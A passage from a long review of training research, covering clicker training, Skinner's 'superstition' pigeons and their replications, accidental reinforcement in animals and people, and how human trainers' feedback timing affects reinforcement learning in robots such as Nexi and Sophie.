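Larger experiments, which are less likely to miss a modest benefit, have not found one either. *The click is not the trick* (Gilchrist, Gunter and colleagues, 2021) reports three experiments with 89, 75 and 90 untrained puppies, again comparing a click, a spoken sound and food alone. In the first, the puppies learned to sit for increasingly long periods. Those that received only food did better than those that heard the spoken sound, while the clicker group fell between the two and did not differ reliably from either.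 The other two experiments found no reliable differences. The samples were large enough to detect medium-sized effects, but a small advantage remains possible.

In some studies, animals have learned faster with a click than with a spoken signal. Wood trained two groups of ten dogs to approach and touch a target, and the dogs that heard a click needed over a third less training time than those that heard "good". The animal behaviourist Patricia McConnell finds this unsurprising, because a click starts and stops abruptly, sounds like nothing else around the dog and varies less than a voice. A 2020 study of miniature pigs, *Clicker Training Accelerates Learning of Complex Behaviors but Reduces Discriminative Abilities*, also found faster learning with a click, but the pigs trained by voice did better when they later had to tell objects apart. These studies suggest that a click can be a better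 signal than a word, but neither had a group that received food alone, so they don't show whether the animals needed a signal.

Goats learned a shape-matching task faster with a tone and water than with water alone. But they also heard a different tone after mistakes, so the study cannot show which tone helped.

### Was the food really late?

Dorey and Cox defend the clicker on the grounds that most of the studies taught simple behaviours and delivered the food promptly, whereas trainers use a clicker mainly when they can't reward the animal right away. Gilchrist and colleagues tried to address this objection. In their second experiment, the puppies had to touch a cone while the trainer was up to almost six metres away, and in the third they had to touch particular blocks in a row of five. The click gave no reliable advantage in either experiment.

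Video recordings from the first two experiments show that the food arrived on average 2.5 to 4 seconds after the behaviour, depending on the experiment and the group. Delays of a few seconds had greatly slowed learning in Grice's rats, so it is surprising that the puppies trained with food alone kept up with the others.

The most likely reason is that the dogs could see the food coming. Chiandetti and colleagues noticed that their trainers bent towards where they delivered the treat, and suggest that this movement may have acted as a signal. If so, these studies compared a click plus a moving trainer with a moving trainer alone. They are good evidence that a clicker adds little when the owner stands near the dog, but they don't tell us much about late food that arrives without warning, which a hidden feeder would test more fairly.

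The trainer's skill is another possible explanation. The two trainers in the bread-box study had only basic experience of the method. The trainer in the puppy experiments had worked with shelter dogs for seven years but had no formal training credentials. Chiandetti and colleagues note that nobody had systematically studied the effect of a trainer's expertise. An unskilled trainer may mistime the click, which could cancel its benefit.

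### Clicker training for a robot dog

Kaplan, Oudeyer and colleagues (2002), in *Robotic clicker training*, applied the method to an enhanced version of AIBO, Sony's four-legged robot. They wanted to teach it unusual behaviours and sequences of actions that it would be unlikely to produce by itself.

The patent *Training of autonomous robots* gives an example of such training. To teach a robot to dig, the trainer breaks the task into steps the robot can already manage, such as sitting and then waving hello. A signal equivalent to the click guides the robot from one step to the next. A separate signal, equivalent to food, comes only when the robot has performed the whole behaviour.

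Kaplan and colleagues implemented clicker training on a robot and argue that the technique is promising for pet robots. Their abstract reports no comparison with another training method and no measure of how late the trainer's signals were, so it does not show whether clicker training is faster or causes fewer mistakes.

The choice of behaviours also makes timing easier. Sitting and waving are whole actions that can last a second or more, so a signal that comes half a second late may still arrive during the right action.

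### The click is late too

A well-timed click would help the dog that sits and then stands up while its owner fumbles for a treat. The dog hears the click while it is still sitting, and the owner can then take a few seconds to find the food. The owner's reaction time still delays the click, because the owner has to see the dog sit, decide to click and press the button.

A trainer's reaction time does no harm if the dog stays seated for two seconds, but a fast agent will already be doing something else. Adding a click wouldn't help the agent's trainer, because pressing the "good" button already gives the reward and no food has to follow. Live feedback to an agent therefore already has the advantage that a clicker gives a dog trainer, but it is still delayed by the trainer's reaction time, which a clicker can't remove.

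A badly timed click may be worse than none. If the click has become a reward, it will strengthen whatever the animal is doing at that moment, as the coloured light did for Cronin's pigeons. If it works as a marker, it will make the wrong behaviour easier to remember when the food arrives. Dorey and Cox quote a training manual that tells owners to give a treat after every click, even an accidental one. This keeps the click a reliable sign of food, but the dog then gets both a click and a treat for the wrong behaviour.

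It is much less clear how late a click can be before it does harm. The 30-second delay in the maze experiments was far longer than any normal reaction time, and in 2018 Dorey and Cox still listed the delay between behaviour and click as a subject for future research. The limit probably depends on how quickly the animal moves from one behaviour to the next. A click half a second late could be harmless when a dog is learning to lie still but useless when it is learning to touch a target for an instant.

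## Experiments in which rewards coincide with behaviour by accident

A badly timed click still depends on something the dog did, even if it strengthens the wrong behaviour. Experimenters can remove that dependence by delivering rewards on a timer, whatever the animal does. A reward may still follow some behaviour by chance and make that behaviour more likely, which psychologists call accidental reinforcement.

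Researchers have made two claims about accidental rewards. The stronger claim is that they create arbitrary new habits, so a careless feeder could teach an animal almost anything. The weaker claim is that they maintain habits the animal has already learned.

### Food every 15 seconds

The bolder claim dates back to Skinner's 1948 paper *'Superstition' in the Pigeon*. He kept pigeons at 75% of their well-fed weight and put each one in a cage for a few minutes a day. Every 15 seconds, a clock moved a food hopper within the bird's reach for five seconds, regardless of what the bird was doing.

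Six of the eight birds developed habits so clear that two observers counting them could agree perfectly. One bird turned anticlockwise two or three times between feedings. Another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage, and a third tossed its head as if lifting an invisible bar. Two swung their heads and bodies from side to side, and one made brushing or pecking movements towards the floor without touching it. Skinner had not noticed any of these movements before the regular feeding began.

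Skinner explained the habits by a feedback loop. A bird happens to be turning when food appears, so it turns more often. This makes it more likely to be turning when the next food arrives, which strengthens the habit further. Most turns bring no food, and these weaken the habit, so food must come often to sustain the loop. Skinner found that intervals of 15 seconds between feedings worked very well and intervals of a minute much less well. He added that a pigeon behaves in much the same way each time it has just eaten, when it is still near the hopper, so if food returns quickly it will probably follow the same behaviour twice.

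Once a habit was strong, it could survive longer waits for food. One bird kept up its habit when food came only every two minutes. Another, fed once a minute, began with a sharp movement of the head to the left, which over many hours grew into a hop from the right foot to the left. When Skinner stopped the food, this bird hopped more than 10,000 times before it almost stopped. Free food then brought the hopping back. But after he stopped the food a second time and restarted it, the bird walked about the cage and never went back to hopping.

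Skinner called this a sort of superstition and compared it to card players' rituals for changing their luck. In later research, superstitious behaviour came to mean behaviour that persists although it has no effect on the reward.

Skinner's paper is only five pages long. Steele (2019), in *Superstition Experiment (Staddon and Simmelhag 1971)*, notes that Skinner did not report how many sessions the birds had, how he identified their responses or how closely each response preceded food. The only behaviour he recorded mechanically was the hopping. In a later book, *Upon Further Reflection*, he wrote that he had repeated the observation many times, "often as a surefire lecture demonstration". Such a demonstration can show that hungry pigeons develop rituals, but not why. Testing his explanation required a record of what the birds were doing each time the food arrived.

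### Recording the whole interval

In *The "Superstition" Experiment*, Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) gave four pigeons food regardless of what the birds did, either every 12 seconds or at irregular intervals averaging eight seconds. An observer pressed buttons to record when each of 16 kinds of behaviour occurred. The birds had between 72 and 137 sessions of free food, with 64 feedings in each.

Every bird settled into a regular sequence. Soon after eating it might circle, flap its wings or peck at the floor. These activities differed from bird to bird and rarely coincided with food. Later in the interval the bird began what Staddon and Simmelhag call the terminal response, which usually continued until the food came. All four birds eventually had the same terminal response, pecking at the wall around the feeder.

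The way the pecking began is the best evidence against Skinner's account. In the first few sessions, three of the four birds mostly kept their heads in the feeder opening, and food most often followed this behaviour. If food strengthened whatever came just before it, they should have done this even more. Instead they abruptly stopped and began to peck the wall. One bird made the change between its seventh and eighth sessions without having pecked in any earlier session, so food could not have strengthened its pecking beforehand. Once the birds were pecking steadily, food did arrive just after a peck, so accidental reinforcement may have helped to maintain the pecking, but it does not explain how it began.

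Other experiments had already suggested an answer. In 1968 Brown and Jenkins lit a key for a few seconds before each feeding, and their pigeons began to peck it although pecking did nothing. A year later Williams and Williams found that pigeons went on pecking a lit key even when each peck turned off the light and cancelled the food. Pigeons tend to peck at things that predict food as well as at food itself. Staddon and Simmelhag's birds had no light before feedings, but they could learn how long food usually took to come.

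Staddon and Simmelhag did not think this explained everything. One of their birds kept its head in the feeder as its terminal response until they changed the feeding schedule, and other laboratories had seen long-lasting habits other than pecking. Staddon and Simmelhag suspected that some of Skinner's rituals were activities from early in the interval, which can be more dramatic than the terminal response. The hopping bird doesn't fit this explanation, because it hopped until the food arrived.

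### How pigeons, doves and chickens look for food

Timberlake and Lucas, in *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior* (1985), report nine further experiments, most of them with free food every 15 seconds. In the first, four pigeons behaved almost identically. After eating, they often circled away from the hopper, then came back and moved along the hopper wall, stepping side to side, bobbing their heads, swinging their necks and bumping the wall with their breasts. This behaviour appeared within the first two sessions. None of the four pecked the wall, and in a later experiment that ran for 50 sessions, only two of four birds did so regularly.

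Skinner listed several of these movements as the separate habits of different birds. Timberlake and Lucas suggest that he concentrated on what was distinctive about each bird and probably made most of his observations early in training. Their own birds also differed, with some scratching the wall more and others swinging their necks more. Accidental rewards may have contributed to these differences, but nearly all the birds drew on the same small set of movements.

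They also repeated the procedure in which Skinner's hopping bird had changed its habit. Four pigeons spent 12 sessions without any food, until they stood almost motionless. When free food returned, the birds resumed the same behaviour along the wall. If the original habit had arisen by chance, at least some of them should have developed a different one.

Real consequences had surprisingly little effect on this behaviour. When pigeons could earn food by staying near the hopper, they didn't consistently spend more time there than when the food was free. In another experiment, staying near the hopper cancelled the food, yet all four birds began by doing it. One continued, and the other three gradually switched to standing off to one side or circling. Other pigeons had done both when the food was free, so the penalty seems to have moved those three from one existing behaviour to another.

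Timberlake and Lucas conclude that frequent food triggers the species' own ways of finding food. A pigeon that has eaten a seed in a field usually walks on and searches nearby, which would explain the circling. When they put the hopper in the middle of the floor, two of four birds walked round it with their heads down, as pigeons do when they search the ground. The movements along the wall are harder to explain. They partly resemble the begging of young pigeons, but Timberlake and Lucas do not settle on an explanation.

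Fernandez and Timberlake (2020), in *Superstition revisited*, extended the work to male and female pigeons, roller pigeons, ring-necked doves and bantam chickens, and found no habits peculiar to individual birds in any of the four experiments. Ingvarsson and Fernandez (2022), in *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response-independent schedules*, add that the doves behaved much like pigeons, while the chickens did almost nothing but scratch and peck at the floor, as wild fowl do when they look for food. Chance pairings cannot easily explain why birds of the same species behave alike but differ from birds of other species.

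Ono (1990) objects in *Superstitious behavior in humans and nonhumans* that experiments like these may not replicate Skinner's, because they concentrate on how animals behave once they have settled down. A chance habit could appear and disappear before then. This is a fair criticism of conclusions drawn from the last few sessions, but it applies less to Timberlake and Lucas, whose birds already behaved alike in the first two. Staddon and Simmelhag's early sessions were more variable, and a few short-lived habits there may have been accidental, though nobody has shown that they were.

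### When earned food becomes free

An experimenter can test the more modest claim by training an animal to do something for food, then delivering the food on a similar schedule whatever the animal does. A pigeon pecking rapidly at a switch will probably have just pecked when the next food arrives, so accidental rewards should be common at first.

A well-known test by Herrnstein and Morse seemed to support the claim. *Some Discriminative Functions of An Incidental Stimulus Adventitiously Associated with Reinforcement* (Cuellar, 1972) describes the test. For nine sessions, a pigeon earned food by pecking a disc, with at least 11 seconds between rewards. For the next 21 daily sessions, food came every 11 seconds whether or not the bird pecked. It pecked slightly less but continued at a substantial rate. In 1970, Neuringer reported that just three earned rewards could be enough to start this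 kind of persistent pecking.

In many other experiments, pigeons pecked much less when food was free than when they had to earn it by pecking. Reviewers differ on how far pecking fell. Ingvarsson and Fernandez say that it often dropped almost to zero, whereas *Effects of prior response-contingent reinforcement on superstitious behavior* (Eldridge, Pear and colleagues, 1988) says that it typically continued at a reduced level.

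Even persistent pecking is weak evidence, because pigeons tend to peck at lit keys when food is coming. Timberlake and Lucas tried to avoid this problem by training two pigeons to peck an unlit wall and two others to turn in circles. Once food came regardless of what the birds did, the pecking quickly disappeared or nearly disappeared. Turning also declined but did not stop. The usual movements along the hopper wall replaced much of the trained behaviour. The pigeons had trained for only three days, however, and a more established habit might have lasted longer.

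Eldridge and colleagues chose a movement that pigeons had no obvious reason to make. Two cameras tracked each bird's head, and a computer delivered food when the head entered an invisible sphere, three centimetres across, near the back of the chamber. The sphere was slightly above normal head height, so the bird had to stretch up to reach it. The researchers had not seen any of the three pigeons do this before training, either without food or during 10 to 13 sessions in which food came every 15 seconds regardless of what the bird did. After training, they again delivered food regardless of behaviour, for 20 to 33 sessions.

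The trained pattern lasted for one or two sessions, and then the birds abruptly went back to moving about near the feeder. For a time they alternated between the two patterns. Eventually they combined them, heading towards the sphere after eating and returning to the feeder several seconds before the next food. Two birds did this reliably. The third bird's trips to the back of the chamber had almost stopped by the 18th session but then partly recovered.

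The trained movement therefore survived in part, but too early in the interval between feedings for a simple accidental reward to explain it. Food came after the bird had returned to the feeder, not immediately after it had visited the sphere. Eldridge and colleagues suggest that the trip survived as the first step of a routine that ended with food. This is plausible, and the trips stopped within a few sessions once the food stopped altogether. But food also makes hungry pigeons more active, and a bird that has just eaten loses nothing by wandering off in a familiar direction. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

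Therapists run a similar test when they treat harmful behaviour, such as self-injury, that was learned because it brings attention. One treatment is to give the attention on a timer instead. If accidental rewards easily maintained old habits, this treatment would often fail. Ingvarsson and Fernandez report that a meta-analysis found strong reductions in problem behaviour, and that therapists have rarely seen accidental reinforcement. When they did, holding back the scheduled reward for a few seconds after the behaviour quickly ended it. The treatment may work partly because people want attention less when they get plenty of it, so these results don't measure the effect of accidental pairings alone.

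### Can a pigeon tell that it did not earn the food?

An animal that knew which rewards it had earned could ignore the accidental ones. In 1978 the psychologist Peter Killeen tested whether pigeons can tell if their own behaviour caused an event. A lit key went dark, either because the bird had pecked it or independently of the bird's pecks, and the bird then pecked one of two side keys to report which had happened. The pigeons were right in 80 to 90% of trials.

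In *Is superstitious responding a matter of detectability?* (2023), Gomes-Ng, Cowie and Elliffe repeated the test with six pigeons and added trials in which the event was a three-second delivery of food. The birds could still tell whether they had turned off the light, but they did little better than chance at reporting whether they had produced the food. Eating may have disrupted their memory of what they had just done, or moved them out of position for the side keys.

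Despite this confusion, the birds had no general bias towards the answer that meant "I did it". They were biased towards the right-hand key, whichever answer it stood for. When the light went out by itself, they were more likely to answer wrongly if they had pecked a moment earlier. Closeness in time can therefore mislead a pigeon about its own influence, but a pigeon that can't tell what caused a reward does not automatically assume that its own behaviour did.

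### Credit to an irrelevant light

Accidental rewards can also change when an animal performs a behaviour. In an experiment Morse and Skinner published in 1957, a pigeon earned food by pecking an orange disc. Food became available at unpredictable times, once every 30 minutes on average. Once an hour the disc turned blue for four minutes. The colour was unrelated to the food schedule, but it came to affect how fast the bird pecked, an effect researchers call sensory superstition. In some cases the rate was consistently higher during the blue light, and in others it dropped to a low level.

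Morse and Skinner again attributed the result to coincidence. At this rate of feeding, only about one blue period in seven or eight would contain a reward. A bird that happened to get food in the first few blue periods would have some reason to peck faster when the disc turned blue, while a bird that got none would have reason to slow down.

Cuellar tested the effect with two pigeons and much more frequent food, available about once a minute. A red light appeared on the disc for 30 seconds or a minute, at irregular intervals of 9 to 15 minutes. Each bird pecked faster during the light at some stages and more slowly at others. One settled into a fairly stable pattern, but the other kept switching between faster and slower pecking. One would expect this kind of drift if the effect depended on a run of luck.

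Cuellar thinks that the birds first slowed their pecking in reaction to the light itself, and that accidental rewards then maintained the slower rate. Ingvarsson and Fernandez raise a similar problem about faster pecking in experiments of this type, since a coloured light that appears before food can make pigeons peck without any accidental reinforcement. With so few birds, sensory superstition is a reasonable explanation of the results, but not the only one.

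The pigeons learned a useful movement, since pecking earned the food, but they wrongly treated the colour as relevant. An agent's policy also ties its actions to situations, so a coincidence could teach it to do the right thing in the wrong circumstances. If a trainer happens to praise a robot for fetching a cup mostly when a lamp is on, the robot may learn to fetch cups only when the lamp is on.

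### Accidental rewards in people

In *Experimental control of superstitious responding in humans*, Catania and Cutts (1963) gave people two buttons. Presses on one were rewarded at irregular times, on average every 30 seconds, and presses on the other were never rewarded. Most people pressed both. They often received a reward after pressing the useless button and then the working one, so the useless press seemed to have helped earn it.

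Catania and Cutts then imposed a minimum time between a press on the useless button and a rewarded press on the working one. People pressed the useless button less, or stopped. This is good evidence that the habit had been kept going by rewards that came soon after those presses. As with Sutphin's rats, though, the change also penalised presses on the useless button by postponing the next reward. The habit also developed alongside a behaviour that did earn rewards, much like the rats' presses on a lever that did nothing.

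People seem to rarely form stable habits when nothing they do affects their rewards. Ingvarsson and Fernandez describe an experiment, published by Ono in 1987, in which 20 undergraduates could pull any of three levers while a timer delivered rewards on fixed or variable schedules of 30 or 60 seconds. Only three students developed consistent superstitious behaviour. Rey and colleagues later found that three of nine students temporarily responded more under timed rewards, but the increase did not recur when those students repeated the condition. Students in both experiments may have formed small habits in behaviour that the researchers did not record.

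Many more people may feel in control. Aeschleman and colleagues asked volunteers either to keep the word "good" on a computer screen or to stop the word "bad" from appearing. The words appeared and disappeared regardless of what the volunteers did. Volunteers were most confident that they had found a method when they were trying to prevent "bad" and it appeared only every six minutes, or never. People may therefore believe that what they are doing works when nothing bad happens. But these were ratings of confidence, and a person can feel in control without repeating any particular action.

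Ingvarsson and Fernandez list these experiments with several others, including one by Wagner and Morris from 1987, and warn that many are difficult to interpret. One reason, which applies to all the human results, is that people use language to make up rules. A single coincidence may give someone the idea that a behaviour earns the reward, and the belief then keeps the habit going.

### Dopamine for a chosen movement

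Food complicates the pigeon experiments because it makes birds peck, search and return to the feeder. In *Dynamic behaviour restructuring mediates dopamine-dependent credit assignment*, Tang, Paixao and colleagues (2023) rewarded mice without food by making their dopamine-producing brain cells sensitive to light. A flash through an implanted fibre then released about as much dopamine as an unexpected taste of sugar. The mice had no lever to press and no particular place to go.

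Each mouse wore a wireless motion sensor while it moved freely in an open box. A program sorted its movements into about 35 types of action, and the researchers chose one as the target. Whenever the mouse performed that action, the system triggered a 0.6-second burst of stimulation. Fifteen mice received the treatment, and ten others had the same equipment but no light-sensitive cells.

The mice's behaviour changed clearly after only 10 to 15 bursts. At first they also did more of some actions that had not triggered any dopamine, mainly actions that were similar to the target or tended to come shortly before it. Very different actions became rarer. With more practice, many of the extra actions faded and the target came to dominate. Sensor errors do not explain the extra actions, since similar movements were misidentified as the target only about once in 98,000 bursts.

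Timing affected which neighbouring actions were reinforced. The researchers looked at pairs of consecutive actions that usually occurred at a particular moment relative to the target. Pairs became more frequent if they usually occurred during the dopamine burst or in the 1.2 seconds before it, but not if they usually came afterwards. Dopamine could therefore reinforce an action that had not triggered it, if the action happened shortly before or during the burst.

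The credit was misplaced at first but later corrected. The dopamine burst always followed the target action but only sometimes followed any given neighbouring action, so repeated experience could separate them. However, the researchers triggered the dopamine as soon as they detected the target, so they did not test what happens when the same other action always comes between the target and the dopamine, as in the example of the turning agent.

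The researchers did test what happened when rewards stopped depending on behaviour. After the mice had learned a second target, they gave dopamine bursts at the same average rate but at random times. The random bursts did not preserve the learned behaviour, which recovered when the bursts depended on the target again. This is the same comparison as switching a trained pigeon to free food, except that no food is present to set off feeding behaviour. The result gives little support to the idea that accidental rewards can maintain a habit for long.

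In another experiment, mice had to perform two target actions in order, with any delay and any other actions in between. Fourteen of 15 learned the sequence. Mice that initially performed the two actions far apart took longer, and they often improved suddenly once the typical gap fell below about two to four seconds. The mice first narrowed their behaviour down to the second action, which came just before the dopamine, and only later to the first. Credit spread backwards from the reward and reached the first action only once that action occurred close enough to the reward.

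### Why existing behaviour attracts stray rewards

Suppose a learner performs action A on 70 of 100 occasions and action B on 10, and 20 rewards arrive at random. On average, 14 rewards follow A and 2 follow B. If the learner strengthens an action whenever a reward follows it, it will strengthen A much more because A was already common, which is how Skinner's loop starts. If it instead compares how often a reward follows each action, it will find no difference, because the average rate is one in five for both.

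The pigeons that kept pecking for free food, but less than before, seem to fall between these two learners. Richard Herrnstein, one of the researchers behind the 11-second experiment, suggested in 1966 that accidental rewards only accentuate behaviour that is already dominant. This fits the evidence much better than the claim that they create arbitrary habits, which has little support. Accidental rewards can probably prolong a learned behaviour for a while, usually at a lower rate, and more easily if the behaviour suits the reward, as pecking suits food. They also seem able to maintain a useless behaviour that regularly comes just before a useful one.

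Nearly every pigeon in Timberlake and Lucas's experiment made the same movements, which suggests that the movements came from feeding instincts rather than from accidental rewards. An agent has no feeding instincts, but its programming or earlier training may make some actions much more common than others, and mistimed rewards will mostly follow those actions. A strange habit in a trained agent is therefore weak evidence of badly timed feedback. Experimenters can check the cause by running the agent again, once with no rewards and once with the same number of rewards at random times, to see whether the habit still appears.

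## When people press the button: studies of human trainers

The action that gets credit for a reward depends on when the trainer presses the button. Programmers have mostly had to guess this timing, usually from psychology experiments that did not involve training an agent.

### From seeing to pressing

Researchers usually assume that a human trainer's delay is between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds. The range comes from studies of response times, such as the psychologist William Hockley's 1984 analysis of search tasks, in which people look for a target and press a key once they have decided whether it is there. Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013), in *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, built this range into the software of a robot called Nexi and treated every delay within it as equally likely. A wrong guess about the delay can make an agent perform worse. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*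 describes an experiment in which a small change in the assumed timing of feedback greatly affected performance.

Judging an action should take longer than spotting a target, because a person searching for a target knows exactly what to look for, while a trainer has to decide whether the action was good and may not be able to tell until it is well under way. The evidence suggests that judging does take longer, but no study here timed the same people on both tasks.

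Mathewson and Pilarski (2017), in *Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Human Control and Feedback*, studied 13 volunteers who wore an armband that picked up muscle activity and had to flex a wrist whenever a simulated robot bent its right arm. The muscle signal lagged about 0.66 seconds behind the robot's movement, which is within the usual range. However, the volunteers were copying the movement, which takes hardly any judgment, and not evaluating it. They could also partly anticipate the movement because it kept repeating.

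The volunteers also trained the robot's left arm with reward and punishment keys. They gave less feedback when they had to flex and press keys at the same time, and the timing of their feedback may also have changed. A feedback delay measured in trainers with nothing else to do may therefore be wrong for busy trainers.

Judging a move seems to take longer. Xu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback*, found that most participants wanted 1.5 to 3 seconds or more per action to label an agent's moves correctly, even in simple games such as moving through a maze. These times don't measure delay, because someone may press after 0.7 seconds and want the rest to get ready for the next move. But they fit Knox and Stone's view that people cannot label single actions when an agent takes several a second.

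### Forty-six people and a flashing prompt

In *CHARM*, Fang, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured people's delay in judging a robot. They set up a screen in the atrium of a university building and recruited 46 people, who watched a simulated robot arm prepare coffee and carry out an assembly task. After every 30 actions, the robot paused and a prompt flashed. The participants then clicked one of five faces, from "very dissatisfied" to "very satisfied".

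Their delays clustered tightly around one second. Fang and colleagues say that this supports Hockley's findings, but a one-second delay is outside the range that Nexi's software allowed for. Part of the difference may come from the equipment, because moving a mouse to one of five faces takes longer than pressing a button already under the thumb.

The study also measured delay from the prompt rather than from the behaviour. Someone who disliked the third of the 30 actions had the other 27 in which to decide, and the delay that matters to a learner would include all of that time. The study therefore measures how fast people answer a question about a robot, which is not quite how fast they react to what it does. Fang and colleagues warn that the delays might be different if the robot never paused.

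Before giving their ratings, the participants answered questions about their personality, education, teaching style, teaching experience, trust in robots and experience with them. None of these correlated more than weakly with delay. People also answered no faster or slower when the robot was doing well. A model that predicted delay from the robot's performance explained 19% of the variation, and adding the questionnaire reduced this to 2%.

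The questionnaire seemed much more useful for predicting the ratings themselves, raising accuracy from 33% to 56%. However, Fang and colleagues divided their 4,655 ratings at random into training and test sets, so the same person's ratings could appear in both. The model could have used the answers to identify each person and based its predictions on that person's ratings in the training set. The same method was available for predicting delay but did not help. People's delays may therefore have varied more from one rating to the next than from person to person, although a badly fitted model would give the same result.

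If so, asking trainers about themselves is a poor way to set the lag. This doesn't contradict the finding that novices and experienced operators step in to help a failing robot at different times, because operators have to decide when a robot needs help, while people responding to a flashing prompt don't.

### Rewards for what comes next

Some feedback comes before the action it is meant for. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) asked 18 people to teach a simulated kitchen robot called Sophie to bake a cake. The robot had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them, pour the batter into a tray and put the tray in the oven. Participants could drag the mouse at any moment to send the robot a reward between −1 and +1, and it kept acting while they did so.

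Participants could also click on an object to make the message about that object. Thomaz and colleagues added this feature to find out what people meant, but the learning algorithm did not use it. The instructions described the messages as feedback and said that participants could not tell the robot what to do.

Following these instructions would have meant attaching object rewards to whatever the robot had just used, but eight of the 18 participants did this with fewer than half of their object rewards. This does not prove that they were thinking ahead, because some of the rewards may have been late responses to an earlier object, and some participants said they had not understood what the object rewards meant to the robot.

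Thomaz and colleagues therefore looked at a less ambiguous case, in which the robot was facing the shelf and someone praised an empty bowl or tray on it. An empty bowl on the shelf is no progress towards a cake, so the praise makes sense only as a hint to use the bowl next. Fifteen of the 18 participants (83%) gave such rewards. In interviews, many said they had used object rewards to point out what the robot should or should not use next.

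Most of the eighteen trainers gave hints although the instructions had asked for feedback. This is good evidence that a programmer cannot prevent early rewards just by telling trainers what the button is for, though the sample is small and being able to click on objects may have encouraged hints.

Hints of this kind are called guidance. Broekens (2011) gives the example of drawing a child's attention to the ends of a shoelace when the child does not know how to begin. A child understands the hint, but Sophie's algorithm could not tell a hint from a reward. If the trainer praised the bowl just after the robot put the spoon back on the shelf, the algorithm treated the praise as a reward for putting the spoon back.

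All but one participant still taught the robot to bake the cake, so the hints did not stop it from learning. Thomaz and colleagues did not measure how much the hints slowed the robot down, or whether it learned any useless habits.

The participants also changed how they taught. Many tried the object rewards, noticed that they had no special effect and gave them up. Over the first three quarters of the training, people gave more and more rewards per action. Several explained that they did so because they had realised their feedback was working. People's choice of what to reward can also depend on the agent's current policy. A measurement of a trainer's timing from the first few minutes may therefore no longer apply half an hour later.

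### Letting trainers talk about the future

Thomaz and Breazeal published a longer journal account in 2008. MacQuarrie (2012) summarises its five experiments, the first being the study with 18 people. In the second, some participants could give guidance separately from feedback, and their robot needed fewer actions to learn the task. This suggests that guidance is useful to a learner that can recognise it, and that the harm comes from treating it as a reward for past actions.

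In another of the experiments, the robot looked at an object before using it, and looked for longer when it was less certain what to do. People gave more guidance when the robot was uncertain. The look gave them time to respond before the robot acted and showed them which object it was about to use.

*Asymmetric interpretations of positive and negative human feedback*, a paper by Thomaz and colleagues, describes negative feedback as being about both what the agent has done and what it should do next. A person who scolds a robot for picking up the wrong object usually wants it to put the object down. In the last of the 2008 experiments, the robot could undo an undesirable action, and it learned faster. Participants were also less likely to feel that it was ignoring their negative rewards.

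In 2012 Knox, Breazeal and Stone adapted TAMER to accept feedback on actions that had not happened yet, because they had seen people give such feedback during informal tests. *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended* suggests that trainers respond to what they think the robot is about to do. In the paper's example, a dog stares at a steak and inches towards it, and most owners would shout before the dog had done anything wrong.

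Their prototype ran on the robot Nexi, which announced its next action aloud while still carrying out the current one. The trainer had four buttons, two for praising or scolding the current action and two for the announced one. The software recorded recent announcements separately from recent actions and allowed for the trainer's delay in the same way for both. In principle, a robot trained this way could learn not to drive into a wall without ever having done so.

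Separate buttons solve the problem only if people press the right ones. Sophie's trainers broke the rules even when they had only one kind of message to send, and a trainer in a hurry could easily confuse four buttons. The prototype shows that the idea can be built, but Knox, Breazeal and Stone had not yet tested whether it reduces mistakes by comparing training with and without the extra buttons. They planned to replace the spoken announcements with movements of the eyes, head and torso, and to use a trainer's tone of voice to work out whether a comment was about the past or the future.

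### What the trainer sees and what the robot is doing

The 2013 study of Nexi, a humanoid robot on wheels, found a source of delay in the robot itself. Knox and colleagues taught Nexi to respond to an object that the trainer moved around the room. It could turn left, turn right, drive forward or stay still, and the trainer rewarded or punished it with two buttons on a presentation remote. The five behaviours included driving up to the object, turning away from it and stopping at the distance people usually keep in conversation.

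When the software switched to a new action, the robot needed time to change speed, so it briefly kept moving in the old way. Suppose the software ends a right turn and starts to drive forward, but Nexi keeps turning for another half a second. The trainer notices the unwanted turn 0.4 seconds after the switch and presses "bad" half a second later. The software applies the feedback to the period from 0.8 to 0.2 seconds before the press, which is 0.1 to 0.7 seconds after the switch. The software recorded Nexi as driving forward throughout that period, so it applies the "bad" to driving forward instead of to the turn.

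The trainer's delay in this example is well within the assumed range, and the software corrects for it. But the software doesn't account for the robot's own delay, so it attributes the feedback to the wrong action. Nexi also turned at only about nine degrees a second, which probably made a change of action harder to spot.

Knox and colleagues made the robot's actions longer so that the trainer had time to judge each one. Turns lasted 2.5 seconds and other actions 1.5 seconds. When the software predicted the same reward for several actions, it repeated the previous action, so the trainer had fewer changes to misjudge. These solutions are sensible for a slow robot but would not suit a helicopter in flight.

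The object's position in the software could also differ from what the trainer saw. Infrared cameras tracked the object, and when the trainer moved it out of their range, the software kept using its last known position. A trainer could then scold Nexi for failing to turn towards an object that the software recorded as straight ahead. Knox and colleagues added an alarm that sounded whenever the cameras lost the object.

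Nearly all the failed training sessions failed because what the trainer thought was happening didn't match what the software recorded. The most common cause was the lost object, not the slow start of a new action. When the object was lost, the software could connect a reward with the wrong situation even if the reward arrived on time and went to the right action. The study is therefore good evidence that real robots connect feedback with the wrong actions or situations, but weaker evidence that timing is the main reason.

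Once the alarm was in place, the trainer taught the remaining four behaviours in four consecutive sessions. Each took 5 to 10 minutes of active training, compared with 27 minutes for the behaviour taught before the alarm. The speedup can't all be attributed to the alarm, because by then the trainer also had a better strategy and another half day of practice.

The only trainer was the study's first author, Bradley Knox, who had helped invent TAMER. He could work out why a session had failed and change the software, which an ordinary user could not have done. Untrained people might run into these mismatches more often, or in different ways. Knox and colleagues say tests with many trainers are needed.

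They also mention an experiment by Crick and colleagues in which people steered a robot to show it what to do. Some watched ordinary video, while others saw only what the robot could sense. Those with the restricted view steered worse, but the robot learned more from them. The participants gave demonstrations rather than rewards, but the result supports the idea behind the alarm, that a trainer should know what information the learner has.

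### Which action did the trainer mean?

A record of button presses contains the time of each press and what the agent was doing. Researchers can use it to measure how often people give feedback, how much of it is positive and how these change during training, but it rarely shows which action a press was for. If a trainer presses "good" just as a robot finishes a turn and starts to drive forward, the press could be late praise for the turn or for something before it, or encouragement to keep driving. The researcher has to decide which it was before calculating a delay, so a measured delay often depends on an assumption about what the trainer meant.

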